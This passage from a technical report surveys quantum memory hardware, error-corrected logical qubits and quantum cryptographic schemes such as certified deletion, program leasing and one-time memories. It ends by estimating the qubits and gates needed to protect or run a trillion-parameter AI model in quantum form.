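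These figures describe the nuclei themselves, not a message sent in from outside. Bright light stored in the crystal has a lifetime of 53 minutes. For pulses containing about one photon, the record is 27.6 seconds, because the many control pulses add noise that can hide such a weak signal. Alice's BB84 states would normally arrive as single photons, so the single-photon record is the relevant one. After 5.6 seconds, the stored qubits had a fidelity of 88 per cent. That is better than any classical memory could achieve, but it means an error rate of about 12 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent Alice tolerated in the earlier example of certified deletion.

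Single ions held in an electric trap do better. Pi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond-Ten-Hour Coherence in a Decoherence-Free Trapped-Ion Clock Qubit*, used two ytterbium ions as one qubit, with |0⟩|1⟩ standing for 0 and |1⟩|0⟩ for 1, so that a disturbance affecting both ions equally cancels out. Each ion individually lost coherence in about eight seconds, but the pair had a coherence time of about 10.5 hours, plus or minus about three hours. Pi and colleagues extrapolated this figure from 1,600 seconds of data, over which the signal fell by about 4 per cent.

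A coherence time of ten hours does not allow ten hours of useful storage. If fading phase is the only problem, qubits in the computational basis are unaffected, but a diagonal-basis qubit stored for a time t gives the wrong result with probability

½(1 − e^(−t/T)),

where T is the coherence time. In certified deletion, the check qubits are in the diagonal basis. With T = 10.5 hours, their error rate reaches 2 per cent after 26 minutes. In the merger example, A kept its encoded program from 1 March to 1 June, which would take a coherence time of about six years. *Quantum-Memory Forensics for Tampered Quantum Seals* (2026) gives similar conversions for other uses. An ion with a coherence time of one hour could hold a usable qubit for between 20 seconds and 20 minutes, depending on the use. For a superconducting qubit with a coherence time of 0.3 milliseconds, the limit is about 0.1 milliseconds.

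The ion pair also had no interface through which Alice could send it a photon. The ions in *A Cavity-Interfaced Register of Trapped-Ion Qubits with Multi-Second Coherence* (2026) had one. Five of them stored qubits for two seconds, each as well as an ion would on its own. Their coherence time varied by tens of seconds from week to week, which the experimenters attribute to magnetic noise in their building.

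Kukharchyk and colleagues call memory a key unsolved problem for quantum tokens. Most of the memories they discuss need cooling to liquid-helium temperatures or below, and many also need strong magnets. The researchers expect banks and governments to be able to afford this, but not private users. The operator of a large AI system could probably afford it too, so for an AI agent, limited storage time is a bigger obstacle than the cost of cooling.

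### Logical qubits

Error correction could extend storage much further. It spreads one *logical* qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly detects and repairs errors without measuring the stored state. If the physical qubits are reliable enough, using more of them makes the logical qubit last longer.

In autumn 2026 the best results came from small numbers of logical qubits:

- Quantinuum's trapped-ion processor Helios achieved a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, according to Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, reports that each increase in the size of the code cut logical errors about 12-fold on average, and that speed is now the constraint.
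- Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), they did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant, meaning that errors could not spread out of control.
- Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its code detects errors but does not correct them.
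- Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would have taken ordinary data centres years.

A scientist who detects an error can discard the run and start again, but someone storing a leased program or a one-shot signing key has only one copy of the state. An error that the machine can detect but not correct may destroy that copy.

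A logical qubit must also take part in computations. Many error-correcting codes protect most operations directly but leave out at least one type that every general-purpose quantum computer needs. The computer performs that type of operation by using up specially prepared qubits called *magic states*. In October 2026 Google used 54 of the 105 qubits on its Willow chip to produce magic states with a fidelity of 99.99 per cent, which means that one in 10,000 is still faulty. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the method reduced errors about 40-fold.

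### Quantum money in the laboratory

The experiments closest to certified deletion seem to be those on quantum money, which uses the same BB84 states. *Experimental investigation of practical unforgeable quantum money* (2017) reported the first experiments with provably unforgeable quantum money, but the experimenters measured each state as soon as they made it, without storing it.

Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory*, added the missing storage step. They encoded random bits in the polarisation of weak laser pulses, stored the pulses in a cloud of laser-cooled caesium atoms, and measured them after release. With an average of one photon per pulse, the error rate was 0.78 per cent, compared with 0.36 per cent without storage. The memory returned 77 per cent of the light.

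The pulses stayed in the cloud for one microsecond. Mamann and colleagues calculate that the money would remain secure for up to six microseconds, in which time light travels 1.2 kilometres through optical fibre. The memory held only one qubit at a time, and the bank reused the same sequence of 28 states 4,000 times to collect enough data. The experiment shows that a real memory can meet the limits on loss and noise, but this one could not store a whole banknote long enough for someone to carry it around.

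Bozzio and colleagues explain that a token scheme which tolerates the loss of half the qubits is completely insecure. A forger can split the token into two halves and give one to each of two verifiers, telling each that the other half was lost, and both will accept. Photon loss is much less harmful in quantum key distribution, because the two parties can build their key from the photons that arrive.

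The same attack works on certified deletion if Alice accepts a certificate with half the results missing and the message can be read from half the qubits. Bob measures half the qubits for the certificate and keeps the other half to read the message. In the europium crystal, the stored light falls to 37 per cent in 27.6 seconds, so half would be gone after 19 seconds even if none were lost on the way in or out. Ordinary fibre also absorbs half the light in about 15 kilometres. With a memory that returns 77 per cent, Alice and Bob could be only about nine kilometres apart if the total loss is to stay below half.

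Uncloneable encryption with Pauli states is even less tolerant of loss when it has no error correction. With a 100-letter key, the receiver measures about 75 qubits, and losing any one of them makes the encrypted bit unreadable. A memory that returned each qubit 77 per cent of the time would return all 75 about three times in a billion. When Bozzio and colleagues wrote their review in 2025, they knew of no security analysis of uncloneable encryption that included experimental imperfections.

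*Quantum Secure Authentication with Color Centers in Diamond* (2025), which they also count as a second token experiment with storage, estimates the performance of a scheme that uses defects in diamond called colour centres. It estimates about 150 nanoseconds of processing per qubit and describes its results as paving the way for an experiment.

### Schemes that need less from the hardware

Some theoretical work now aims to make the hardware easier to build. The error-tolerant leasing scheme of Xu and Takeuchi changes only the classical steps. The sender encodes every four bits of a message as seven, using an ordinary error-correcting code that can repair one wrong bit in each group of seven. Each of the seven bits is paired with a different component of the leased key, so the message can still be recovered if one component in a group is damaged. When the key is returned, the lessor accepts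 the certificate if fewer than about 2 per cent of the checked components give a wrong result.

A code that repairs too many errors would make the scheme insecure. Suppose the sender repeats a one-bit message in every component, and the lessor tolerates one wrong result. A cheating lessee can delete all the components except one, make up the certificate for that one, and pass the check. The lessee can then use the remaining component to read every later message.

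The hardware requirement is stricter than the 2 per cent figure suggests, because each component contains a whole decryption key. If a key has 1,000 bits and an error in any qubit spoils the component, the error rate per qubit can be at most about one in 50,000.

Xu and Takeuchi also found a flaw in Broadbent and Islam's proof for certified deletion, which ignored what Bob learns from the error-correction data. The repaired proof subtracts the length of that data from the number of bits Bob lacks. In the earlier example with 10,000 qubits, Bob lacks about 2,350 bits, of which the mask uses 1,000. Correcting a 2 per cent error rate uses at least 700 more, so the example is still secure.

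For signing keys, researchers aim to store fewer qubits. In the black-box version of Shmueli and Zhandry's first one-shot signature scheme, signing a λ-bit message with a separate key for each bit takes about λ³ qubits, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 128 and constants ignored, that is about two million qubits. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) reduced this to a constant multiple of λ in *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory*, an early version of their work with Huang. Their versions that use real programs instead of black boxes need a constant multiple of λ or λ², depending on the assumptions.

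Part of the saving comes from signing the whole message with one coset state. If the signer measured all 128 message bits at once and started again whenever one was wrong, it would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Shmueli and Zhandry add checking programs that let the signer fix the bits one at a time, measuring and retrying each as it would for a one-bit message. This takes about 256 measurements on average, and they also found a way to handle the bits in parallel. They think similar methods may shrink copy-protected programs, but leave this open.

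*Beyond NISQ Assumptions* (Chen, Liu and Wei, 2026) assumes that the attacker doesn't have a good quantum computer, and gives a construction that doesn't need one. The construction is a *one-time memory*, a token containing two messages, of which the holder can read either but not both. Without some such limit on the attacker, the holder could read the first message, undo the procedure as the user of a copy-protected program does, and then read the second.

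The token consists of n random words of ℓ bits each. The sender encodes each word in BB84 states, with all its qubits in the same randomly chosen basis, and publishes a hash of the word and its basis. To read the first message, the holder measures every qubit in the computational basis and hashes the results. Matching hashes show which words were in that basis, and these words unlock the message. The measurement destroys the other words, which would have unlocked the second message.

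A holder who could compute the hash in superposition could find out a word's basis without measuring the word, and then read everything. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that attackers can compute the hash only on ordinary strings. If the attacker makes fewer than 2^(ℓ/2 − 1) such computations, its advantage is at most

(n + 3)(3/4)ⁿ.

With 100 words of 160 bits each, a token takes 16,000 qubits, and an attacker who computes 10²³ hashes has an advantage of about 3 in 100 billion.

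This assumption may be reasonable for the machines of 2026, but someone who could store the token until better machines arrived could then read both messages. One-time memories also cannot be combined with copy-protection, because the holder of a copy-protected program has to run obfuscated code in superposition, and a machine that can do that can surely also compute a hash in superposition.

### Neural-network weights sent as laser light

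One proposal applies quantum protection directly to a neural network. Kfir Sulimany, Sri Krishna Vadlamani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed it for a hospital that wants to use a company's model without revealing patient data, while the company wants to keep its weights secret. The company sends its weights to the hospital as laser light, and the hospital does not send its data to the company, according to MIT News' *New security protocol shields data from attackers during cloud-based computation*.

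The company's server encodes the weights of one layer in the intensity and phase of very weak pulses. The hospital's optical equipment mixes the pulses according to the patient's data, so that the weighted sum the network needs is in a single pulse. The hospital measures that pulse, uses the result as input for the next layer, and returns the rest of the light, which reveals almost nothing about the patient. If the hospital measured more than it needed, the returned light is noisier, and the server can calculate from the noise how much the hospital may have learned about the weights.

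Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills (2026), in *Quantum-Secured AI*, report over 95 per cent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits (96 per cent according to MIT News), while leaking less than a tenth of a bit per weight and per input number. The design uses standard telecommunications parts and needs no quantum memory, because the hospital uses the light as it arrives. But Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills list a laboratory prototype as a next step, so these results do not come from a complete working system.

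A large model would be harder to protect than one that recognises digits. If each run leaked another tenth of a bit of an eight-bit weight, 80 runs would reveal the whole weight, and a language model typically reuses its weights for every word it writes. Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills propose adding randomness and limiting how leaks build up over repeated use. The server would also have to resend the weights for each word. At ten billion pulses per second, sending a trillion weights would take 100 seconds per word.

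The protocol mainly detects cheating afterwards, when the hospital may already have the information. It also gives no evidence about the company's own copies, since the company keeps its weights as an ordinary file and has to read them every time it prepares the light. An agent that offered its services this way could limit what customers learned about it, but could not show that it had deleted itself.

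### What a trillion-parameter model would need

A model with 10¹² parameters of eight bits each contains 8 × 10¹² bits. The number of qubits needed to protect it depends mostly on whether the quantum states contain the model or only a key to it:

| What the qubits protect | Scheme | Qubits |
|---|---|---|
| every bit of the model | certified deletion at close to one qubit per bit | 8 × 10¹² |
| every bit of the model | certified deletion at 128 qubits per bit | 10¹⁵ |
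| every bit of the model | leased program at 1,024 qubits per bit | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| a 256-bit key | uncloneable encryption with 99 extra qubits | 355 |
| a 256-bit key | Broadbent–Islam certified deletion, perfect devices | about 2,500 |
| a 256-bit key | the same with a 2 per cent error rate | about 5,000 |
| a decryption key | copy-protection with 100 coset states of 256 qubits | 25,600 |

Current hardware can't meet the requirements in the first row, even though the qubits never have to interact. Mamann and colleagues sent one state every 35 microseconds. At that rate, sending eight trillion states would take almost nine years, and their memory could store each state for only a few microseconds. With error correction using 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, the owner's memory would need 8 × 10¹⁵ physical qubits, whereas Willow has 105.

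A few thousand qubits are much more realistic. Laboratories can already prepare and measure that many one after another, so the missing component for certified deletion of a key is a memory that can hold them all for days or months with few losses. But anyone who decrypts the model with the key to run it can copy the weights.

To prevent that, the model would have to run inside a quantum computer as an obfuscated program. Only the coset states and the numbers the program is working on would need to be in quantum form. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 50,000 eight-bit numbers, and the computer keeps them all until it can undo the calculation. Storing them would take 40 million logical qubits, or 40 billion physical qubits at 1,000 per logical qubit.

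The number of operations is a bigger problem. If the model uses every weight for each word, it performs about 10¹² multiplications, each followed by an addition. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers reversibly and adding the result to a total takes roughly 100 three-qubit gates. Computing one word and then undoing the computation therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ gates. A machine that performed a million of these gates per second, one after another, would need more than six years per word. Running a million gates in parallel would reduce this to a little over three minutes.

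For the machine to process one word with only a 2 per cent chance of failure, each gate can have an error rate of at most about one in 10¹⁶. Even if Helios's failure rate of 0.0005 per cent applied to every gate, the machine would make about a billion errors per word. If every increase in code size continued to cut errors 12-fold, ten more increases would be enough, although each requires more physical qubits. Every three-qubit gate also uses up several magic states, which would have to be about as reliable as the gates.

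These figures leave out the overhead of obfuscation. If ordinary computers ran the model under homomorphic encryption, the quantum computer would only have to run the small program that checks and decrypts the answers. If this program took a billion gates per answer, the same machine could run it in about 17 minutes, one gate at a time. But the program also has to be obfuscated, and no known obfuscator is fast enough even for one this small.
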